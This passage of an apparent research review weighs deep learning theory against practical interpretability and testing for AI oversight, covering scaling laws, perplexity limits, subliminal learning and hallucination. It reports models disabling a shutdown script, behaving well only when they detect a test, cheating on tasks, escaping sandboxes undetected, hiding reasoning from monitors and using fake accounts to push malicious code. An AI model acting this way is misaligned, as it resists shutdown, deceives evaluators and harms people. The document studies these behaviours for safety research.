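The main obstacle was a problem called compounding structureless errors. An interpretation describes a network's weights only approximately, leaving small errors with no apparent pattern. A worst-case proof has to allow for the case where all these errors push the answer in the same wrong direction. If there are 10,000 of them and each can shift a result by 0.01, the proof must allow for a shift of 100. If their directions are random, the typical shift is about 1. Proof checkers can verify long mathematical proofs, but they can't tighten a bound like this.

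In 2024, Wilson Wu and others applied the method to networks that had learned the operations of mathematical groups. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, since a verifier program can measure both how tight the bound is and how much computation the proof takes. This gives interpretability researchers a better standard than whether an explanation sounds plausible. Gross and colleagues suggested handling the residues by accepting heuristic guarantees about typical cases. The centre, which had supported their work, takes this approach and gives up the certainty that makes proofs attractive.

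### Who checks the assumptions

Neyman and colleagues don't require the estimator to verify the explanation it receives. Suppose a training procedure tries many sets of weights and keeps one that, by chance, fails unusually often. An algorithm that watched the training could report this but might have no short way to prove it, so the estimator would have to accept the report without proof. Verification could multiply the computing time by the number of weights, which is impractical for a model with billions of them. Instead, their method would be guaranteed to be accurate on average over the randomness of training. Learning mechanics also makes mostly average-case claims, so it has the same limitation for an overseer worried about one particular model, which may be an exception to the average.

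The explaining algorithm also has to pick out the right details. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the centre, objects that scheming may not improve a model's performance in training. An algorithm with limited capacity would still have to explain the scheming, while leaving out countless other details that are just as irrelevant to performance. Matolcsi does not see what would make it do this.

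People could partly check an estimator by training a network to fail on a trigger of known frequency and seeing whether the estimate matches. But they can't confirm by counting failures that an ordinary model fails one time in a billion, so their confidence in that estimate has to come from knowing why the method works. Such knowledge mattered in Wu and colleagues' own research, where a mathematical analysis of errors led them to make two corrections to the algorithm. When they removed the corrections, the squared error stopped falling as networks got wider.

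So the centre's approach still needs a human-readable theory of the estimator. That is more manageable, because people would have to understand one method instead of every network it is applied to. In a comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, Dmitry Vaintrob called for a less ambitious version of the programme that focuses on validating the assumptions behind such analyses. Hilton called the comment probably the best critique of the agenda he had read. Vaintrob's version would be the most useful to overseers in the near term, since they could learn when a presumption of independence is safe even if the larger plan fails.

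### Who decides what to estimate

An estimator also needs a precise definition of failure. Neyman and colleagues imagine a detector built from a team of AI models that investigate each output, and they acknowledge that a smarter model could fool it. The estimate would then accurately give the probability that the detector flags an output, but it would leave out the harm that the detector fails to detect.

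In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to. He favours a system that follows users' current preferences and leaves hard questions to their future judgement. Such a system would have to distinguish improving the world from persuading users that the world has improved. People have to decide what counts as harm, and a readable theory of deep learning wouldn't settle that for them either.

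The probability also depends on which inputs the model receives. Winer accepts that nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask for homework help, so developers would have to learn the distribution of requests from data. An estimate based on last year's requests could be badly wrong once users find a new purpose for the model.

### Is a number enough?

For some kinds of oversight, a trustworthy number would be enough. A regulator could forbid deployment above a certain probability of catastrophe, and a developer could train the model to lower the estimate. Wu and colleagues tried a harmless version of this by training a small network to imitate another without running either on samples. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Training a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe would be riskier, because the model could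 learn to exploit the estimator's errors. Winer therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it.

A failure probability is less useful for deciding how to respond. Two models could each have a failure probability of one in a billion, but one might fail when a user describes a rare combination of medicines and the other when it has a chance to disable its monitoring. A developer might fix the first with a warning or a filter, but would probably want to withdraw the second. Overseers with duties like those in Article 14, who have to interpret outputs and recognise unexpected behaviour, also need to know what kind of failure to expect.

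They would not necessarily learn this from a formal explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a complete record of a network's arithmetic on one input is already a formal proof of its output, but rarely an illuminating one. The centre hopes eventually to detect when a model gives a good answer for an abnormal reason, which would at least show people which outputs to investigate. Winer says he can't begin to explain how this would work.

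Readable explanations can also mislead, as Barez and colleagues warn, and an overseer would be better off with an accurate number than with a convincing but wrong explanation. But researchers can pursue both readable and machine-checked explanations, and even Christiano doesn't treat them as exclusive. He describes the centre's work as a backup in case more ordinary methods fail, and thinks the large majority of alignment research should aim to build scientific understanding.

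## The case for relying on other tools

Overseers already have behavioural tests, tools that monitor a model in use, and simple ways of reading or altering its internal activity. Many safety researchers would rather improve these than wait for a theory of deep learning. They argue that the theory is too coarse and is developing too slowly, that simpler methods are good enough, and that understanding networks helps people build more powerful ones.

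### The wrong quantities

A developer could know a model's loss and sharpness exactly and still have no idea whether it will deceive its users. *Quick Paper Review*, an Alignment Forum response to Simon and colleagues, argues that the theory they want, learning mechanics, would leave this gap because it deals in averages. It offers no hope of working out which algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit that network. In this respect it is less ambitious than even moderate versions of mechanistic interpretability.

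The reviewer also thinks that most of the theory's results explain facts that experimenters already knew. Such explanations can be strong evidence for a theory, as when Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for a long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit with no adjustable numbers, but they give engineers nothing new to use. The reviewer accepts hyperparameter transfer (tuning a small model and using its settings to train a large one) as an exception, but thinks engineers could have found it by experiment or with a simple model of linear layers. Deep learning engineers told the reviewer that academic theory had not helped them with language models. But Simon told Imbue that developers used hyperparameter transfer widely. Neither Simon nor the reviewer gives figures.

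The reviewer's preferred alternative is the toy model, a tiny network that isolates one phenomenon. "Toy Models of Superposition" showed how a network can store more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent five features as five directions around a circle, as long as the features rarely occur together. This work led to sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. At least one leading AI company uses variants of them in production. The reviewer considers this line of work more productive than all of deep learning theory, though its mathematics is simpler.

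*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the quickest way to predict a complex agent may be to run it in its actual environment. If so, detailed knowledge of its internals won't reveal what it will do in a new one. That would also be a reason to use coarse theories, which might predict such behavior, though only for a limited range of questions.

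It is unclear which questions those are. A commenter on the review points out that almost any substance can behave like a gas, whatever its molecules are, while the force that breaks a metal bar can depend on the details of that bar. Some traits may resemble gas pressure. For example, how common reward-seeking becomes over a training run might depend on a few averages. Whether one strange sentence defeats a model's safeguards probably depends more on the details of that model, as with the metal bar. Nobody has yet shown that any trait behaves like gas pressure, so the objection holds against learning mechanics as it stands.

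### Decades of work

Thermodynamics took about 25 years to get from Carnot's analysis of engines to its main laws. Safety researchers often plan for much shorter periods. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues say they want their work to be useful within about ten years. They particularly value results within two to five years, because they think human-level AI could arrive by then.

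The reviewer of Simon and colleagues' paper also finds the past decade discouraging. Theorists already had sophisticated mathematics in 2016, when Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random labels showed how little it explained. It has since become more sophisticated but not much more useful. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's success is recent and that little work has gone into its theory compared with other sciences, and the reviewer accepts both points.

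A long wait makes a theory less valuable, but not worthless. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the most dangerous period will come after the theory is ready. If the costs and chances of success are equal, the theory has to be more than three times as useful as a tool available today to be the better investment. That is a lot to require, but a theory that worked for every future model could be that useful.

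Nanda and colleagues have a second reason for wanting quick feedback, which would apply even if human-level AI were 20 years away. Without it, researchers can spend months on an idea that goes nowhere. A commenter on their post objected that this way of thinking steers people away from important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have fared badly if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to pursue it. But they think too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. The commenter's examples are also less persuasive than they seem, because people forget the scientists whose curiosity led nowhere.

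### Simple methods on current models

Nanda's team used to try to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Disappointed by the progress, they now start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task on a current model as a proxy for it, and try the simplest methods first.

Their main example comes from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team suppressed the model's awareness of being tested with a steering vector, which researchers can make by recording a model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts and taking the difference. Subtracting a multiple of this vector from the model's activity while it ran raised the misalignment rate to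 about 8%.

Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, which came from a single pair of prompts. Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity, without knowing how much error would be acceptable. They learned more once they tried practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly didn't. The team still finds autoencoders useful for discovering things they weren't looking for. The reviewer's case for toy models relies on the success of sparse autoencoders, so these results weaken it.

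Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned while solving a series of math problems that it would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

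Both examples show that researchers can do a lot without a theory, but both depend on assumptions. The Gemini diagnosis assumed that the written reasoning was a good guide to what the model was doing. In the Sonnet case, the vector might have contained something related to misalignment as well as test awareness, and so caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they call it an important possibility to check. With a theory of how networks represent features, researchers could work out when a vector isolates one concept, which they now have to test case by case.

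Nanda and colleagues would welcome a complicated method if it verifiably worked on an important task, and they mention singular learning theory specifically. Patterning comes closest to meeting that standard so far, although it reduced a large reward model's biases but made it less accurate elsewhere.

### Studying models from the top down

Other sceptics think researchers have been studying neural networks at the wrong level. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) compares the task to forecasting the weather, which meteorologists do without tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. Neural networks, like the atmosphere, are complex systems with properties that no single component has. They often behave much the same even after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part.

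One interesting argument for relying on other tools is that an explanation short enough to hold in mind has to leave things out. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth of the space. If a summary that short captured the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. The summary will tend to omit unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie.

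Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, and then strengthen or suppress them. Steering vectors work in a similar way. They argue that developers can use such methods to make models safer without having a mechanistic account of them.

Their criticism targets explanations of trained networks and applies less well to a theory of training. The rule that changes the weights fits on one line, however many weights there are. The training data is the larger obstacle, because nobody has a short description of the structure in a trillion words of text. The weather comparison partly supports the case for theory, since forecasters ignore molecules but solve equations of fluid motion that physicists derived from Newton's laws. Learning mechanics is also an attempt to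 find simple laws at a higher level. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, but it applies to representation engineering too, because a single direction for honesty is also a summary.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was long the best-known advocate of understanding networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the team now concentrates instead on research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main aims are to monitor models for misalignment that they don't put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

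Lindsey gives two reasons. Recent models can do more reasoning internally, so people who read only their written reasoning may miss more problems. And after recent models attacked real people and systems, investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Together with DeepMind's decision a year earlier, this is good evidence that researchers close to the most advanced models expect more from practical tools than from full reverse-engineering. They may hold this view partly because a team with a new model to audit every few months will feel pressure to do short-term work, even if slower research is worth more overall.

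Lindsey's team still plans basic research on how models think and generalise, so the change is less of a rejection of theory than it first appears. Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, and researchers working on patterning and trait selection are trying to answer much the same question.

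### Understanding that speeds up AI

Anyone who can explain why networks learn can probably train better ones, and Simon and colleagues count better engineering among their aims. This objection is strongest when combined with the first, because a theory that predicts a model's loss but not its honesty would mostly benefit AI developers and help overseers very little.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and science writer, acted on a related concern in November 2026, when he replaced his free online textbook, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, with a statement (Nielsen, 2026). He had written the book for beginners between 2011 and 2015, when he expected human-level AI to be many decades away. He now accuses the leading companies of knowingly endangering humanity and does not want to train people to contribute to their work, "even in a very small way".

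Nielsen also argues that technical alignment can make matters worse. He thinks the basic danger is that advanced AI will help people discover technologies that are cheap, destructive and hard to defend against. For example, a match costs about a cent, but societies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on fire protection. If AI made technological progress 100 times faster, a century's worth of such problems, from nuclear weapons to the hole in the ozone layer, could arrive in a year. Aligned systems would not prevent this, since people could use obedient machines to develop the same technologies. Customers and governments would also accept aligned systems more readily, which would speed up AI development.

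This is a serious argument against technical safety work in general, but it isn't a reason to prefer tests and monitors to theory. Good tests also make AI easier to sell, and companies can use them sooner than a theory. Someone who accepts Nielsen's reasoning should probably work on slowing AI development or on society's defences.

Theorists who reject his conclusion can still choose subjects that should do less to make models powerful, such as which traits training spreads, rather than optimisers. Safety and capability are hard to separate completely, because a model that stops gaming its grader is both safer and a better product, and a developer could use patterning to instil any property that is easy to measure.

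The objection also depends on what engineers would have discovered without theorists. If they could have found hyperparameter transfer by experiment, as the reviewer believes, the theory did little to speed up AI, but it also can't be credited with hyperparameter transfer, its best practical achievement. A sceptic therefore can't consistently claim both that the theory accelerated AI and that it didn't help engineers.

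### Models that suspect a test

Relying on other tools instead of theory also has problems. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that testers found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that reviewers using interpretability tools in Anthropic's own audit found signs of awareness influencing a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or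 worse, or by how much.

One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

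In the worst case, a model might never misbehave when it suspects a test but do so 1% of the time otherwise. A tester would then need about 300 runs in which the model suspects nothing to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. If only 4% of runs are like that, the tester needs about 7,500 runs in total. Even then the results could mislead, because the model may be least suspicious in routine situations where it has little incentive to misbehave.

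Monitoring deployed models is an obvious fallback, but in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that many of the properties it relies on are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. An article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of their figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't detect work done this way.

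A monitor that sees only actions has its own weaknesses. In simulated escapes from the least protected of several sandboxes (restricted computing environments), Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

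### Better tests or better theory?

Researchers are already improving the tests without waiting for a theory. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a new version of Petri, the company's automated auditing tool, whose scenarios are more realistic and harder to recognise as tests.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in words, and another to reconstruct the state from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal states represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods. Overseers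 will have to keep checking the descriptions this way until someone can explain when they are reliable.

Tests can show that newer models behave better when tested without showing why. During one of the UK institute's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute agree that newer models behaved better in later tests, but disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

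*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thinks the test is a simulation. This helps overseers interpret a failed test, but a passed test is still ambiguous.

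Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by changing what the newer models believe about their situation and checking whether the good behaviour survives, much as Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its grader. Theory can help testers design such experiments by identifying two explanations that ordinary tests don't distinguish, even if it can't yet predict which is correct.

Developers choose a new model's data and rewards before they have a model to test. Apollo Research still values tests for generating hypotheses about current training methods. Developers can also experiment on smaller models first, but they then need some reason to believe that the results will carry over. A theory of how traits spread and generalise could supply that reason, but a more precise theory of loss and sharpness would not.

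## Whether theory has predicted behaviour that overseers care about

Researchers have theories or fitted laws for four things that matter to overseers: how skill grows with computation, how one model passes traits to another, why chatbots state falsehoods confidently, and why training on a narrow task can make a model behave badly elsewhere. Explaining a behaviour after it has been observed is weaker evidence for a theory than predicting it, but the explanation can still be useful if it helps people decide what to change.

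### Scaling laws

A scaling law usually has the form

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α),

where C is the computation used in training and E is the loss that would remain however much computation developers used. Researchers fit A and α to the results of smaller runs. The second term is the reducible loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for language models. Ten times the computation then leaves 10^(−0.05), or 89%, of the reducible loss. If E is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.7, the larger run should reach about 2.59. Halving the reducible loss would take 2^20 times the computation, or about a million times.

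OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two successful predictions from these laws. The company accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and it also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But it described some abilities as hard to predict. For example, larger models had been doing worse on a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of by how it turned out, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

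Simon and colleagues class scaling laws with the simple empirical laws of physics, such as Boyle's law for gases and Hooke's law for springs. Scaling laws, like the edge of stability, give engineers a number to check, but their success is stronger evidence that training is regular than that anyone understands it.

### Why loss says little about a single behaviour

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p over many pieces of text, where p is the probability the model assigned to each piece given the text before it. Suppose one piece in a million depends on a dangerous skill, and p on those pieces rises from 1% to 99%. The average loss falls by ln(99)/1,000,000, or about 0.000005, which is too small to notice on a loss curve.

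Overall skill is easier to forecast because a broad score is also an average, so surprises on individual tasks partly cancel out. But success on a single long task can change quickly while the loss falls smoothly. For example, if a task takes 20 correct steps and the chance of getting each one right rises from 90% to 95%, the chance of completing it rises from 12% to 36%.

Honesty is even harder to predict. As a model gets better at predicting text, it gets better at continuing both honest and deceitful passages, and its loss doesn't determine which kind it will produce when it responds to a user.

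A more accurate model can even have a higher loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model achieves a lower loss only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another answers with 99% confidence and is right 92% of the time. The second is more accurate but has a higher loss (0.378 versus 0.346), because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes.

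### Computation thresholds in law

Legislators have nevertheless used the link between computation and skill to identify models that are likely to be powerful before anyone tests them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws, and all three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

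Such a threshold goes out of date when developers find methods that lower the loss at the same C. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws largely assume that more advanced AI will come from scaling up pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Such models fall below California's threshold however capable they are. Lowering the threshold also has a drawback, since *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) points out that too broad a definition imposes unnecessary rules on relatively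 harmless models.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the average loss in natural logarithms. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Perplexity reflects improvements in efficiency, unlike a count of operations.

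Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they understand what their models are doing and have better tools to watch them. He does not say where the first limit should be. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

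Pachocki also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's code. The losses fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

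Pachocki says a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" at 0.68–0.7, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At the recent rate, a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in four to five months. An overseer could therefore estimate when a company will reach that range, but could not tell from the forecast which capabilities will appear there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, as thezvi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

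### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He published Anthropic's loss curve, but he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns later from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability.

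| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper one.

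Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses 19 open reasoning models to estimate how much capability improves at a given perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially once a limit gives companies a strong reason to improve their models in other ways.

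Developers could also easily manipulate the measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan points out that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to some text that occurs, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare, because companies divide text into pieces differently and test on different data.

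The most important objection for alignment is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *Physics of RL* supports this concern in theory, predicting that more environments favour reward-seeking. A limit could therefore slow the growth of general skill while making reward-seeking, which overseers want to prevent, more common.

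These objections apply most strongly to a limit based on loss alone, and Pachocki proposed using other measurements too. Kaplan would add the capability of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The evasion tests directly measure something overseers care about, and no scaling law predicts it.

### Subliminal learning

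Developers often train one model on another's outputs after filtering out anything objectionable. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows that the second model can still pick up an unwanted trait from the first, even when the remaining text seems unrelated to that trait.

Cloud and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number in the right format and trained a second copy, the student, on the rest. The student wasn't given the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another experiment, the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned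 answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

A short theorem explains why this can happen. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀. The teacher takes a small step of size ε in the direction Δ = −∇L_T, which lowers its loss L_T. For the owl teacher, L_T could measure how weakly the teacher prefers owls. The teacher's output on any input changes by approximately εJΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of that output with respect to the weights.

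The student now learns to match the teacher's output on that input by minimising half the squared difference between them. Its first step of gradient descent, with learning rate η, is

δ = ηε JᵀJΔ.

The inner product of the two steps is therefore

Δ·δ = ηε ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ηε‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. Because ∇L_T = −Δ, the student's step changes L_T by about −Δ·δ, which is zero or negative. The student therefore gets no worse at the teacher's task, and usually gets slightly better, even if the input is unrelated to that task.

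A model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the teacher's training only adds 1 to w₁, so Δ = (1, 0). If the student imitates the teacher on the input (1, 1), both of its weights move by the same amount, and the step has a positive inner product with Δ. On the input (0, 1), the teacher and student already agree, so the student learns nothing.

The argument fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher. Its derivatives then differ from the teacher's, and its outputs differ for reasons unrelated to the trait, so the inner product can have either sign. The experimental results mostly fit this condition. Traits usually did not pass between different base models, but they did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share their starting weights. In a smaller test, a teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, and a student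 learned only to match three extra outputs of the teacher on images of random noise. The student then recognised more than half of real digits if it had the same starting weights as the teacher, but a student with different starting weights learned almost nothing about digits.

The theorem appeared in the same paper as the experiments, so it was not a public forecast, but it added to them by identifying a condition that experimenters could vary. It holds for every input, which is unusual for deep learning theory, but only for one small training step, and it can't be used to predict how strong the effect will be. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) that the effect in language models depends on a few word fragments and that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppresses it, neither of which an overseer could have learned from the theorem.

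In practice, developers should keep track of where training data comes from. If a model turns out to be misaligned, they should avoid training its close relatives on its outputs, however harmless those outputs look, and use a teacher model with a different origin. Companies rarely say which models wrote their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether they follow this practice.

### Hallucination

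A hallucination is a confident false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models produce them for statistical reasons, and that common tests reward guessing.

Their argument compares writing an answer with judging one. Suppose a question has v valid answers and w wrong ones. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge by accepting an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/w. We can test this judge on an equal mix of valid answers, in the proportions found in the training data, and wrong answers picked at random. Let m be its error rate. Then the rate at which the model writes wrong answers satisfies

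error rate ≥ 2m − v/w − d,

where d measures how far the model's total probability for the accepted answers differs from their true frequency.

The proof adds up the judge's two kinds of mistake. The model gives each wrong answer the judge accepts a probability above 1/w, so the share of wrong answers accepted is no greater than the probability that the model writes one of those accepted wrong answers. The model gives each answer the judge rejects a probability of at most 1/w, so the valid answers among them have a total probability of at most v/w. The rest of the model's probability on rejected answers is on wrong ones. The true frequency of the rejected answers exceeds the model's total probability for them by at most d. Adding these bounds gives 2m ≤ error rate + v/w + d.

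For a birthday, v is 1 and w is 364, so v/w is about 0.003. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time and d is close to zero, the model must write a wrong birthday about 40% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler estimate for arbitrary facts like birthdays, where no pattern connects one person's to another's. They use the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate the share the model has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has had only pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

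The bound explains a familiar failure, but it also makes a prediction that researchers could test by counting facts in a training set. Kalai and colleagues mostly illustrate it with examples. In one, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished model, which could answer "I don't know".

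Most tests discourage models from admitting ignorance, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with only a 30% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing. Of ten influential benchmarks examined in the paper, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's post accompanying the paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column shows what their scores would be if each wrong answer lost a point.

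| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer | Score with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating a confidence target t in the instructions of existing tests and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 1.8 points on average by guessing.

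Test designers have partly adopted the idea. In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, whose main score deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining, which corresponds to a target of 50%. The company later added the test to its overall index. But the paper's proposal was to change the scoring of established tests, and many of those still reward guessing. The scoring argument needs only elementary probability, so this case shows that theory doesn't have to be deep to be useful to overseers.

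### Emergent misalignment

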